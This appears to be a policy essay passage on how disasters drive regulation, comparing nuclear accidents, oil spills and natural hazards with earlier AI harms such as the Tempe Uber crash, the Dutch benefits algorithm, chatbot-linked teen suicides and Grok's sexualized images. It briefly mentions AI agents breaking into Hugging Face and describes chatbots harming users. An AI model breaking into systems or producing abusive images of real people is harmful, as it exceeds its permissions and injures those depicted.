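In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people respond to what an accident signals about the future as well as to the damage it does. A train crash can kill many people without causing much alarm beyond the victims' families, because people think they understand trains. A small accident with an unfamiliar and dreaded technology can cause much more alarm, because people take it as a sign that the experts do not have it under control and that something far worse may follow.

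Three Mile Island fits Slovic's account well. Regulators and companies had treated a severe accident as almost inconceivable, and then spent five days unable to say what was happening inside the reactor. The account also gives some support to the "greater future harms" part of Birkland's definition, because it explains how an accident with no confirmed deaths could frighten a country. AI systems are also unfamiliar and poorly understood, so a fairly minor AI failure could have a similar effect.

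But an accident can act as a signal only if people hear about it. The Fermi accident was also a partial meltdown that experts had not expected, and it was close to a much bigger city. In 1979, though, reporters were at the plant, a hit film about a nuclear plant was in cinemas, and an anti-nuclear movement was ready to explain what the accident meant.

Slovic thought the Three Mile Island accident had cost society more than any other accident in American history, partly through stricter regulation and greater reliance on more expensive energy. His claim assumes that the accident caused the nuclear industry's decline, which is doubtful.

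### The orders had already stopped

American utilities ordered 44 reactors in 1973, by Walker's count, but only 11 from 1975 through 1978. Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten* gives a peak of 41, with two orders in 1978 and none in 1979. The 1973 oil embargo had raised fuel prices and inflation, and electricity use grew more slowly than utilities had planned for. These conditions hurt nuclear projects more than coal projects because reactors cost more to build and utilities had to borrow more for them.

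In a blog post, Koomey and Hultman (2011) compared the dates when American reactors were started, finished and abandoned to assess how far the 1979 Three Mile Island accident was to blame for the industry's troubles. About 40% of the cancellations came before 1979, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Growth in electricity demand fell from about 7% a year in the early 1970s to around 3% by the end of the decade. Utilities usually wanted spare capacity of 15% to 20% above peak demand, but they had at least 30% from 1975 to 1984. Interest rates reached about 20% around the time of the accident. France, Germany and Britain also had rising costs and delays without an accident of this kind.

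The accident may still have had an effect. Koomey and Hultman accept that the new safety rules raised costs and delayed some of the plants under construction, and Time reports that five companies had dropped plans for nine plants since the accident. The 40% figure, which Hultman and Koomey (2013) repeat for 1960 to 2010, also means that 60% of cancellations came after the accident. Some of those would have happened anyway, but nobody knows how many. Koomey and Hultman judge that the other causes together mattered more for new orders, but concede that no one will ever be able to divide the blame exactly.

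In a working paper, *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue that the Three Mile Island accident halted the growth of the American reactor fleet. They start from the goal of 1,000 plants by 2000, but the government had given up on that number before the accident. In 1978, the Department of Energy expected 500 plants at most and perhaps only about 200. The accident cannot explain why utilities had already stopped buying reactors, though it may well have made it harder for the industry to recover once demand and interest rates improved.

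There is strong evidence that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led to stricter rules, fairly good evidence that it frightened voters, and weak evidence that it stopped new reactor orders. Someone who looked only at the years after the accident could easily conclude that it had caused all three.

### Chernobyl and the two conventions

On April 26, 1986, operators at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine lost control of a reactor during a safety test. Explosions blew the roof off the building, and fires spread radioactive material across much of Europe. Unlike the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, Chernobyl had no containment structure. Thirty-one plant employees and emergency workers died soon afterward, and the authorities permanently resettled about 130,000 people. Doctors found about 1,800 cases of thyroid cancer among children in Belarus, Ukraine and Russia between 1990 and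 1999.

The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours about the Chernobyl accident. Workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected unusual radiation two days later, and Moscow admitted the accident only after Sweden demanded an explanation. This exposed a gap in international law, because no general treaty required a country to tell others that a radioactive cloud was heading towards them. Three Mile Island had not exposed this gap, and other governments had mostly treated it as an American problem they could learn from.

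In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident, governments adopted two conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). One requires a country to notify others quickly of an accident that could affect them, and the other sets out how countries can ask for help and provide it. Governments agreed quickly for several reasons. Fallout had landed on many countries at once, and nobody doubted where it came from. The Soviet Union already belonged to the IAEA, which employed nuclear experts and lawyers who could draft a treaty. The agency had also issued voluntary guidelines on notification and assistance in 1984 and 1985, so negotiators had existing text to build on. Under Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet government had reasons to appear more open, and it gave foreign experts a detailed account of the accident that August.

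The conventions that governments adopted within five months of Chernobyl covered what to do after an accident, not how safe a reactor had to be. Countries did not adopt a binding convention on the safety of nuclear plants until 1994, and even that relied largely on reports and peer review. Chernobyl is therefore a limited example of a disaster producing a treaty quickly, because the quick agreement covered only the measures that were easiest for governments to accept.

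In response to Chernobyl, reactor operators from East and West founded a world association in 1989 to review one another's plants. They modelled it on INPO, which the American industry had created after Three Mile Island, so ten years later the earlier accident also contributed to international cooperation.

Sweden responded more strongly to Three Mile Island in 1979 than to Chernobyl, which contaminated Swedish land. Its parties were already divided over nuclear power before Three Mile Island. Within days of that accident, the Social Democrats dropped their opposition to a referendum, and in March 1980 voters chose a gradual phase-out. Parliament set 2010 as the final date. After Chernobyl, the government kept to this policy and added a plan to close two reactors early, which it abandoned in 1991. Six Swedish reactors are still running. The approaching election in 1979 and the Social Democrats'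 wish to get rid of a divisive issue seem to have influenced Sweden's response more than the amount of fallout did.

### Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The accident received the same top rating on the international scale as Chernobyl, but the IAEA's members agreed only on a voluntary action plan. They already had the conventions on notification and assistance, and most of the harm on land was in Japan.

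Chancellor Angela Merkel's government had extended the lives of Germany's 17 reactors only a few months before the Fukushima accident in March 2011. Within days of the accident, it ordered the oldest ones to shut down, and in June parliament voted to close all of them by 2022. The last three stopped in April 2023, a few months late because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

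Other governments with the same information did much less. France and Britain ordered safety reviews and kept their nuclear programmes. In February 2012, less than a year after the accident, the NRC approved construction of two reactors in Georgia, its first such approval since the 1970s. Japan shut down all its reactors for inspections but began restarting them in 2015.

Most of what set Germany apart was in place before the tsunami. The country had a large anti-nuclear movement, which had grown since the 1970s, and a Green Party that had already served in government. That government, a coalition with the Social Democrats, had passed a phase-out law in 2002, so Merkel could return to a policy that officials and utilities knew well. The 2010 extension of reactor lifetimes was unpopular, and an important state election was due two weeks after the accident. The Greens won enough votes to lead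 a German state government for the first time.

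## What oil spills, earthquakes and hurricanes show

Birkland thought Three Mile Island did so little to change the debate in Congress because the harm was invisible and two coalitions were already entrenched. We can't tell from nuclear accidents which mattered more, because both were true at once. Oil spills, earthquakes and hurricanes make a better comparison because all three do visible damage but differ in who is ready to use it to press for change. Environmental groups had demands prepared for the next big oil spill, and scientists and engineers had theirs for the next earthquake. After a hurricane, few witnesses asked Congress for much beyond help with rebuilding.

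### Oil on the shore

In January 1969, a well blew out beneath a Union Oil platform off Santa Barbara, California, and about three million gallons of oil escaped. Television showed volunteers trying to clean dying seabirds on the city's beaches. By the end of the year, Congress had passed the National Environmental Policy Act, which made federal agencies study the environmental effects of their projects. Farrow, Brinson and colleagues (2016) write in *Environmental attitudes in the aftermath of the Gulf Oil Spill* that disasters of this period "seemed to mobilize the U.S. public". The spill's own effect is uncertain, because concern about pollution was already growing before it, just as reactor orders were already falling before Three Mile Island.

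Congress found it much harder to agree on who should pay for oil spills. From the mid-1970s, members argued about whether a federal law should override stricter state laws, and bill after bill failed. On March 24, 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Birkland credits public outrage at the visible damage with ending a fourteen-year deadlock. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 made companies liable for more of the damage they caused and required new tankers to have double hulls. Both houses supported it unanimously, according to *Oil Spill Commission's Recommendations*, a post by the environmental group NRDC.

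In the hearings that Birkland coded, 39% of testimony about oil spills was event-centred, compared with 17% for nuclear power. Birkland (2019) recalls in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, a draft conference paper, that after the Exxon Valdez spill environmental groups were much more likely to testify than before and more likely to name particular spills, while oil industry representatives were less likely to appear. The industry representatives who did appear talked about oil spills in general and avoided linking the problem to the Exxon Valdez.

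Unlike the nuclear industry after Three Mile Island, oil companies had no success to point to. Everyone on the committee had seen the oiled birds and sea otters on the news, so a company witness who brought up the spill would only have reminded them of the damage.

Birkland thinks the setting made the pictures more powerful. Alaska stood for untouched wilderness, and the same amount of oil in an industrial harbour might have looked like more pollution in a place that was already dirty. Birkland also credits the technology that let broadcasters send live pictures from a remote coast, and wonders whether the spill would have had the same influence twenty years earlier. The Santa Barbara spill partly answers this, since it happened twenty years earlier and people saw pictures of it too, but it was close enough to Los Angeles for a television crew to drive there.

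The Exxon Valdez spill may account for much of the 39% figure, because Birkland's oil series ends with the hearings that followed it. Other spills also helped get the law passed. During the 17 months Congress took to finish the Oil Pollution Act, several more tankers spilled oil in American waters, including one off Huntington Beach, California, in February 1990. This fits well with Kingdon's suspicion that events have the most effect when several come close together.

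Most oil spills get very little attention, however visible the oil is. The federal ocean agency responded to 178 spills in 2009 and to 60 spills and other incidents in 2010 (Hoffbauer and Ramos, *Social and Political Convergence on Environmental Events*, 2014), but the public remembers only one of them.

### A larger spill and no new safety law

On April 20, 2010, gas from a well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and killed 11 workers. Nearly 5 million barrels of oil escaped over the next 87 days, roughly twenty times as much as the Exxon Valdez had spilled. Oil again coated birds and beaches, and the Sierra Club and Greenpeace had been campaigning against offshore drilling for years. Yet Congress did not pass a law as strong as the one it passed in 1990, which suggests that visible harm and an organized coalition are not enough.

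A Senate committee unanimously approved a drilling safety bill that summer, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 112-1*, but the bill never became law. Two years after the explosion, former members of the presidential commission that had investigated it published a progress report as Oil Spill Commission Action (2012). They complained that Congress had "yet to enact any legislation" in response. They gave Congress a D, the oil industry a C+ and the Obama administration a B, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress falls short on oil spill safety, panel says* (2012).

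The administration did much more. It suspended deepwater drilling in the Gulf until October 2010 and issued new drilling regulations, which were part of the reason for the B (Scientific American, *Government and Industry Get So-So Grades on Oil Spill Prevention Efforts*). It also reorganized the Minerals Management Service, which had both collected the government's income from drilling and policed its safety. By the next report card, the former commissioners thought that offshore drilling was safer than before the spill and that the ability to respond to a spill had "substantially improved" (Efstathiou, in *Panel Report Card*). They were not neutral, since they were judging how far others had followed their advice, but they had no obvious reason to flatter the industry.

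Congress eventually passed the RESTORE Act in 2012, which sends 80% of the Clean Water Act fines from the spill to restoration work in the Gulf. But in June 2013, Boesch (2013), a former commissioner, told a House committee that Congress should write many of the new safety measures into law and that it had not yet dealt with liability limits. The Oil Pollution Act, passed in response to the Exxon Valdez disaster, had capped a company's liability for damages from an offshore well at $75 million, and the commissioners wanted to change that cap.

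The result looks more like Three Mile Island than like the Exxon Valdez, because regulators and the industry changed more than the law did. NRDC blames partisanship for the failure in Congress. That is probably part of the explanation, since Republicans won the House in November 2010, but members of both parties had agreed on a bill in the unanimous committee vote a few months earlier. Regulators' success may also have reduced the pressure to legislate. The committee's chairman had to argue that legislation was still necessary after the Interior Department had taken "a number of important actions". The Gulf coast also had many oil rigs and rig workers, unlike Prince William Sound. With only two spills to compare, nobody can tell how much each of these factors mattered.

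### Whether the pictures drove the attention

Hoffbauer and Ramos used the Deepwater Horizon spill to test the idea that striking images draw public attention to an environmental disaster. They followed 13 organizations through 2010: five newspapers, Greenpeace, the Sierra Club, five oil and drilling companies, and the White House. They identified 34 weeks in which at least one of them was unusually active, and scored each week from 0 to 5 for how easily a photographer could have captured what was happening.

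The week of the explosion had a visual score of 5, with a rig on fire and helicopters trying to rescue the crew. But it was one of the busiest weeks for only one of the 13 organizations, Transocean, which owned the rig. The peak came almost seven weeks later, when oil was washing up on beaches and the visual score was 3. Nine of the organizations were then having one of their busiest weeks, and the other four were all oil or drilling companies. The companies said more after BP had sealed the well, when they could describe what they had learned. Trade groups had been just as quiet after the Exxon Valdez spill.

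The correlation between a week's visual score and the number of active organizations was 0.25, which was not statistically significant. Hoffbauer and Ramos conclude that the organizations were mostly responding to one another. The result only slightly weakens the claim that pictures set the timing of attention, because with 34 weeks of data, a real correlation of 0.25 could easily fail to reach significance. The correlation they found between attention and the passing weeks was only slightly stronger, at −0.30, and it counted as significant because they used a lenient threshold. The explosion also happened on a Tuesday night, so newspapers had only five days left to cover it that week.

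They also compared weeks within one very visible disaster. To find out whether visible harm gets more attention than invisible harm, they would have had to compare that disaster with one that nobody could photograph, as Birkland did with nuclear power.

### How long opinion moved

Public opinion about offshore drilling changed quickly after the Deepwater Horizon explosion and then mostly changed back. *Focusing Events and Public Opinion* (Bishop, 2014) used a survey in which largely the same people answered the same question about drilling in September 2008 and in the autumn of 2010. Opposition rose from 24% to 35% and strong support fell from 44% to 20%, though most people still supported drilling.

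The two interviews were two years apart, and petrol had been very expensive in 2008. People who cared a lot about petrol prices were more likely to support drilling, so cheaper petrol may account for part of the fall. Bishop therefore combined polls by different companies into a monthly series. Opposition jumped in April and May 2010 and was close to its old level by August, within weeks of engineers stopping the leak, though it stayed slightly higher. Bishop estimates that the whole shift lasted three to six months. Hoffbauer and Ramos cite a 2011 poll in which 69% of Americans favoured more offshore drilling, the highest share since the summer of 2008.

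Farrow and colleagues looked for a change in broader beliefs, such as whether people are abusing the environment and whether the earth is running out of room. They compared national survey answers from 616 people in 2009 with answers from 790 people from October 2010 onwards, and found no significant difference. Their second survey began about three months after the leak stopped, so it would have missed a rise in concern that lasted only through the summer. The spill changed how people thought about drilling for a few months, but there is no good evidence that it changed how they thought about nature.

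Bishop's most surprising result was that, after the spill, people in places that depended on offshore drilling supported it far more than other Americans did, although in 2008 their views had been much the same as those of similar people elsewhere. Bishop estimated that two extra oil jobs per 1,000 made a typical moderate who had somewhat favoured drilling about 17 percentage points less likely to oppose it. Living in a county where oil had washed ashore made no clear difference once Bishop allowed for these jobs, but the survey included few people from those counties.

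After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the people with a stake in the issue included many who wanted to protect their jobs from new rules. An accident can therefore mobilize people to defend an industry, even in towns where one might expect them to criticize it.

### Earthquakes and hurricanes

Earthquakes and hurricanes both do obvious damage, flattening buildings and leaving thousands of people homeless. Comparing them is therefore a better test of how much organization matters than comparing disasters that differ in almost everything. Birkland found that scientists, engineers and state officials used earthquakes to argue for stronger buildings and better research. Witnesses at hurricane hearings mostly talked about relief and did not form a lasting group.

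On Birkland's scale of tone, which runs from −1 to +1, testimony on earthquakes became much more negative when it addressed a particular event, while testimony on hurricanes hardly changed. One would expect this difference if only earthquakes had an organized set of critics. Birkland's later book *Lessons of Disaster* makes a similar comparison using *New York Times* stories from January 1990 to October 2002.

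| | Earthquakes | Hurricanes |
|---|---|---|
| **Tone of testimony about a particular event** | −0.42 | −0.26 |
| **Tone of other testimony** | −0.06 | −0.23 |
| **Newspaper stories, 1990–2002** | 345 | 376 |
| **Stories about an actual event** | 135 | 363 |
| **Share of those that discussed mitigation** | 16% | 4% |
| **Share of those that discussed recovery** | 29% | 28% |

"Mitigation" means anything that makes the next disaster less harmful, such as stricter building codes or keeping houses off a flood plain. Reporters wrote about recovery equally often after earthquakes and hurricanes, but they were four times as likely to discuss mitigation after an earthquake. They also kept writing about earthquakes when none had happened, but in almost 13 years they wrote only 13 stories about hurricanes in general, six of them about science, mostly forecasting.

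This supports Birkland's account with a different source and later dates, although the evidence comes from one newspaper and the same researcher. It also suggests a problem with using event-centred testimony to measure how much events matter. Nearly all the hurricane stories were about an actual hurricane, because hardly anyone was raising the subject at other times. A high share of event-centred testimony or stories can mean that events are powerful, or that nobody raises the subject between them. For oil spills, the first explanation is more plausible because environmental groups were active throughout.

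The tone scores also need careful interpretation. According to Birkland's lecture slides, witnesses discussing a particular earthquake talked mainly about disaster relief, as hurricane witnesses did. The federal earthquake programme was the main subject only when witnesses were not discussing a particular earthquake. Some of the harsh testimony after earthquakes may therefore have come from people angry about slow aid. Earthquake and hurricane testimony differed more clearly in quiet periods, when earthquake experts still talked about prevention and hurricane witnesses still talked about relief.

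The experts' patience led to the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Act of 1977, which set up a research programme on predicting earthquakes and reducing their damage. The Act was partly a response to earthquakes in Alaska in 1964 and in San Fernando, California, in 1971, so the experts had to keep working for six years after the second one. Hurricanes had no equivalent until 2004, when Congress created a programme to reduce wind damage. Congress modelled it on the earthquake programme and included it in the law that renewed that programme.

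Birkland, Camilleri and Warnement (2014), in *Idea Emergence Agenda Change, and Learning*, argue that researchers miss this kind of build-up when they study one event at a time. Their example is aviation security, where the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988 and the explosion of TWA Flight 800 in 1996 had already led officials to debate many of the measures that Congress adopted after September 11.

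Besides organization, the two hazards differ in predictability and geography. Forecasters can see a hurricane coming, while an earthquake arrives without warning and might seem to need more explaining. Earthquake experts were also concentrated in California, a rich state with a large delegation in Congress, whereas hurricanes hit different states in different years. Geography may have made the coalition possible.

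Hurricane Andrew in 1992 and Hurricane Katrina in 2005 also came too late to appear in the congressional testimony Birkland studied. His focus on Congress is another limitation, because states and cities write most building codes. Florida adopted a much stricter statewide code after Andrew, but a researcher who read only congressional hearings could easily conclude that nobody was working on stronger houses. None of these cases shows how legislators would respond in a parliamentary system, where one party may control both the government and the legislature and committee hearings matter less.

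### Policies without publics

Peter May, a political scientist, described the politics of natural hazards as "policies without publics". Ordinary people have little involvement in such policies because the subject is technical and no social movement has formed around it. A person who loses a house to an earthquake wants money to rebuild, and has little reason to spend ten years campaigning for better steel frames. Experts therefore have to push for prevention as well as come up with the ideas for it.

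Specialists can obtain a national programme without a mass movement behind them, as they did with the 1977 earthquake law. They also faced no equivalent of the nuclear industry's defenders, because no group defends earthquakes. But builders, property owners and local officials may object to the cost of safer buildings, and experts have trouble overruling them without public support. According to *Lessons of Disaster*, few states outside California planned for earthquakes, and their building codes usually ignored the risk.

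Relief is much more popular with politicians than mitigation. Birkland and Waterman point out that presidents and members of Congress enjoy claiming credit for sending money to disaster areas. The Clinton administration learned from the slow federal response to Hurricane Andrew that fast aid wins political support. Congress created grants for mitigation in 1988, but communities could get them only after a disaster. From then until mid-1996, the government spent less than 2% as much on these grants as on general disaster relief. A 2005 study for an institute of building specialists estimated that every dollar spent on mitigation saves four dollars.

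Experts can also lose a program they have won, with little public protest. In 1997, the Federal Emergency Management Agency started Project Impact, which helped towns and local businesses prepare for disasters together. Seattle took part, and some people credited the project with limiting the damage there when an earthquake struck near Olympia, Washington, in 2001. The Bush administration ended the project that year, saying it was ineffective. A few members of Congress tried to restore its $25 million in funding but failed, partly because hardly anyone outside Washington, D.C., had spoken up for it.

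## Why earlier AI harms did not become the disaster

AI systems had hurt many people before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Campaigners were usually ready to take up these harms, as they were for earthquakes but not for hurricanes. However, they mostly asked for safer test cars, fairer welfare offices and better protection for children, and few people saw the harms as a sign that much more capable AI might be dangerous.

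### A pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Insurance Journal (2019) describes this as the first death in the United States involving a self-driving vehicle. The public and officials heard about it at almost the same time.

The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognized her as a pedestrian. According to Fortune (2018), it classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. Uber had switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking and relied on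 the operator in the driver's seat to step in. The operator was looking down at a phone until about a second before the crash.

The board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg, who had taken drugs and was crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber closed its testing in Arizona, according to METRO Magazine's *NTSB releases preliminary report on fatal Uber self-driving car crash* (2018), and later made the Volvo's emergency braking available while Uber's software was driving. The National Transportation Safety Board asked federal regulators to review automated test vehicles before allowing them on public roads, the magazine reported in *'Inadequate safety culture' to blame for Uber's automated vehicle crash* (2019). But the board can only make recommendations. It sent them to the federal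 road safety agency, the state of Arizona, an association of motor vehicle administrators and Uber.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2013, the Dutch tax authority began using an algorithm to score applications for childcare benefit by how likely they were to contain errors. The algorithm was partly self-learning, and it treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor. Civil servants who used the scores could not see the reasons for them. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the authority suspended the benefits of people the algorithm had selected and asked them for more evidence, often without telling them what was wrong. If one signature was missing, the authority could demand a large sum, payable immediately.

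The authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers of fraud. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* reports that some lost their homes, some died by suicide, and the overwhelming majority of the victims came from immigrant backgrounds.

Whistle-blowers, lawyers and the national ombudsman had all warned officials, but most of the public heard about the scandal only in 2018. The algorithm became public knowledge a year later, according to a Politico article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of press reports about harm involving AI. The Dutch cabinet fell over the scandal in 2021, after Parliament's first investigation.

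A second, tougher parliamentary inquiry, into fraud policy and public services, produced the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024). According to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024), the hearings revealed that government services had come to put preventing fraud ahead of helping people, that budget cuts had left less help with forms, and that stricter laws punished innocent mistakes. Even Amnesty, whose report was about the algorithm, calls the algorithm a "small but important" part of the scandal.

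### Teenagers and chatbots

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in the spring of 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on August 26, alleging that ChatGPT isolated their son from the people he loved. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) calls the suit the first of its kind against the company. In both cases, the public and officials learned of the death months later, when the family sued.

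By mid-October 2025, families had filed six lawsuits against the two chatbot companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025). Google and Character.AI agreed to settle Garcia's lawsuit in January 2026, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

State governments responded faster than Congress. In November 2025, New York became the first state to regulate companion chatbots, according to the law firm Fuchsberg. California had signed its law a month earlier, but it took effect later. solm8's *Google & Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits* reports that Garcia helped develop the California law with state senator Steve Padilla, and that on January 8, 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue a chatbot company. Intelligibberish's *States Are Racing to Regulate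 AI Chatbots for Minors After Teen Suicides* (2026) counted 78 chatbot bills in 27 states that February. solm8 and Intelligibberish are small websites, so the count of bills is best treated as approximate.

Garcia's work on the law is a clear example of mobilization, but companies also mobilized. OpenAI and the child-safety group Common Sense Media together backed a California ballot initiative on protections for chatbot users, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. A company that helps write the rules may be able to keep them narrow, although OpenAI may also have wanted the protections.

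### Grok's images

In late December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI gave its chatbot Grok a new image-editing tool. Anyone on the social network X could reply to a photograph and ask Grok's account for an altered version, which Grok then posted publicly. Interest surged on December 31, when Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Users asked Grok to undress real women and children.

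*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before, and estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition and estimated just over three million sexualized images, including more than 23,000 of children. The figure for children was extrapolated from 101 images in a random sample of 20,000, so sampling error alone could make the true number about 20% higher or lower.

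Governments reacted within days. By January 6, Grok was drawing criticism from around the world (Chan, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*). Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. X limited image creation to paying users on January 8 and announced a ban on pictures of real people in revealing clothing the following week. The ban did not cover Grok's own app or website.

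The scandal also changed European law. In mid-January, the European Parliament said it would push for a ban on "nudifier" tools, according to Eunews. Lawmakers were already negotiating amendments to the AI Act, but these had not been meant to include such a ban, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026). In March, the European Commission acknowledged that existing EU law did not prohibit AI systems capable of making these images. France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia threatened to block the amendments unless they included the ban, and Parliament later gave the amendments final approval by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

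The EU's ban on nudification apps has applied since December 2, 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The next day, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU (NewsIreland.EU, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online*, 2026). Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened its own investigation of X in January and was still deciding in October whether X had broken the law (The News International, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, 2026). The same article cites a Reuters report that Grok still made sexualized images of people even when users said the people had not consented.

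### Focusing events for other subjects

Birkland's criteria separate the four cases fairly well.

| Criterion | Tempe crash | Dutch benefits scandal | Teenagers' deaths | Grok images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sudden** | Yes | No, it built up over years | Each death was, but the pattern emerged slowly | Yes |
| **Uncommon** | Yes, the first in the country | Yes | Less so with each new lawsuit | Yes, in scale |
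| **Harmful** | One death | Debt, evictions and some suicides | Several deaths, with the cause in dispute | Millions of abusive images |
| **Concentrated** | One road in one city | Parents, mostly from immigrant backgrounds | Families with teenagers | Mostly women and girls |
| **Known to public and policymakers together** | Yes | No, officials had earlier warnings | Mostly, through the lawsuits | Yes |

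The Tempe crash and the Grok images meet every criterion, and the teenagers' deaths come close. The Dutch scandal fails two of the criteria, yet it is the only one of the four that helped bring down a government. Slow harm can evidently do a lot of political damage once journalists and members of parliament expose it.

AI had several focusing events before July 2026, but none became the disaster, probably because other policy communities took them up. Vehicle regulators dealt with the Tempe crash, a committee on fraud policy with the Dutch scandal, and people who already worked on protecting children from technology companies with the teenagers' deaths. The law firm representing Kentucky had played a leading part in lawsuits over opioids and social media, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. These groups had agencies, laws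 and legal arguments ready, whereas the people who worried about advanced AI had few of these, especially in 2018.

The European response to Grok supports this explanation particularly well, because the scandal persuaded legislators to add a ban on one use of AI to the AI Act, the main European law on AI, while they were delaying its rules for many other uses. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a press release on the final vote, the same amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, until August 2028. One of the two lawmakers in charge said that Parliament was "pressing the pause button on the AI Act".

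There is also some evidence against this explanation. Searches for "AI regulation" rose from almost nothing when the press reported Adam Raine's death, so some people connected it with AI in general. In November 2025, 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose a moratorium on state AI laws, which would have affected much more than chatbots for children. The Dutch scandal also became known abroad as a story about algorithms, and in 2025 somebody submitted Melissa Heikkilä's Politico article as testimony to a committee of Maryland's legislature. These effects extended to AI policy in general, but not to the idea that people might lose control of AI.

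The harms probably made that last step difficult. Slovic argued that an accident frightens people when it signals that something worse may follow. A car that mistakes a pedestrian for a bicycle suggests that AI is not good enough yet, and the obvious remedy is better AI. Grok did what its users asked, so the pictures suggested that people would abuse the technology and that xAI had not tried hard to stop them. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. Readers can reasonably conclude that xAI should have hired more people without thinking about superintelligence.

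The Raine case comes closest to raising the question of whether developers can control their systems. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its safeguards can become less reliable during long conversations, and that most experts doubt companies can eliminate unwanted behaviour entirely. Campaigners could have used this small failure to make a product behave as intended to ask what would happen if a far more powerful system failed in the same way. But most of the public understandably saw the case as a story about a boy and his parents.

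### Slow harm, disputed causes and divided campaigners

Some of these harms may have built up too slowly, or fallen on people too scattered, to become a focusing event. This fits the Dutch scandal, in which each family received its own letters and many assumed there had been a mistake. It partly fits the teenagers' deaths, which became public one lawsuit at a time. It does not fit the Tempe crash, which took seconds, or the Grok scandal, in which millions of images appeared in public in nine days.

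Disputes about the cause explain more. The Tempe investigators blamed the operator first, which made it easier to see the crash as a case of distracted driving. In the Dutch scandal, people could blame harsh laws and stubborn officials as much as the algorithm, and they would have been largely right. In the teenagers' cases, the companies can argue that a young person already had mental health problems, and nobody can show what would have happened without the chatbot. Character.AI also argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected its chatbot's output, but the judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed. The settlement ended the case before the chatbot's contribution could be tested at trial.

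It was much clearer that Grok had caused the harm, because its own account had posted the images. That may be one reason the scandal led to a binding ban in under a year. But if disputes over what caused the harm were the main obstacle to concern about advanced AI, the Grok scandal should have increased that concern more than the other cases did, and there is little sign that it did.

The remaining explanation is that people who worried about extreme risks and people who worried about present harms belonged to separate advocacy coalitions, so neither made much use of the other's events. People who expect a warning shot often use examples other than past AI harms. The chief executive Russell quoted thought of Chernobyl, and Elmore invented a disaster in intensive-care units. Eight years after a self-driving car killed Herzberg, Wooldridge named a lethal software update for self-driving cars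 as a possibility.

Many critics think talk of extinction helps AI companies. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI executives with tobacco companies, which responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives instead talk about future dangers, which makes current problems such as discrimination and deepfakes look small. He says that US and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI, but that the president of the European Commission was repeating the extinction warning by September 2023.

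In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue that warnings of catastrophe work as advertising, because a product that could end civilization must be very powerful. They also object to treating AI as one thing, since the word covers many technologies that have little in common and a fact about one system may not be true of another. If they are right, nobody should expect a car crash, a fraud algorithm and a chatbot to serve together as evidence about "AI" as a whole.

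This is a good objection to grouping the Tempe crash with ChatGPT, but it is less convincing for the later cases. OpenAI and xAI, which made the chatbots involved in the Raine and Grok cases, are also trying to build much more powerful systems. How well they control their present products is evidence, though far from conclusive, of how they would manage the next ones.

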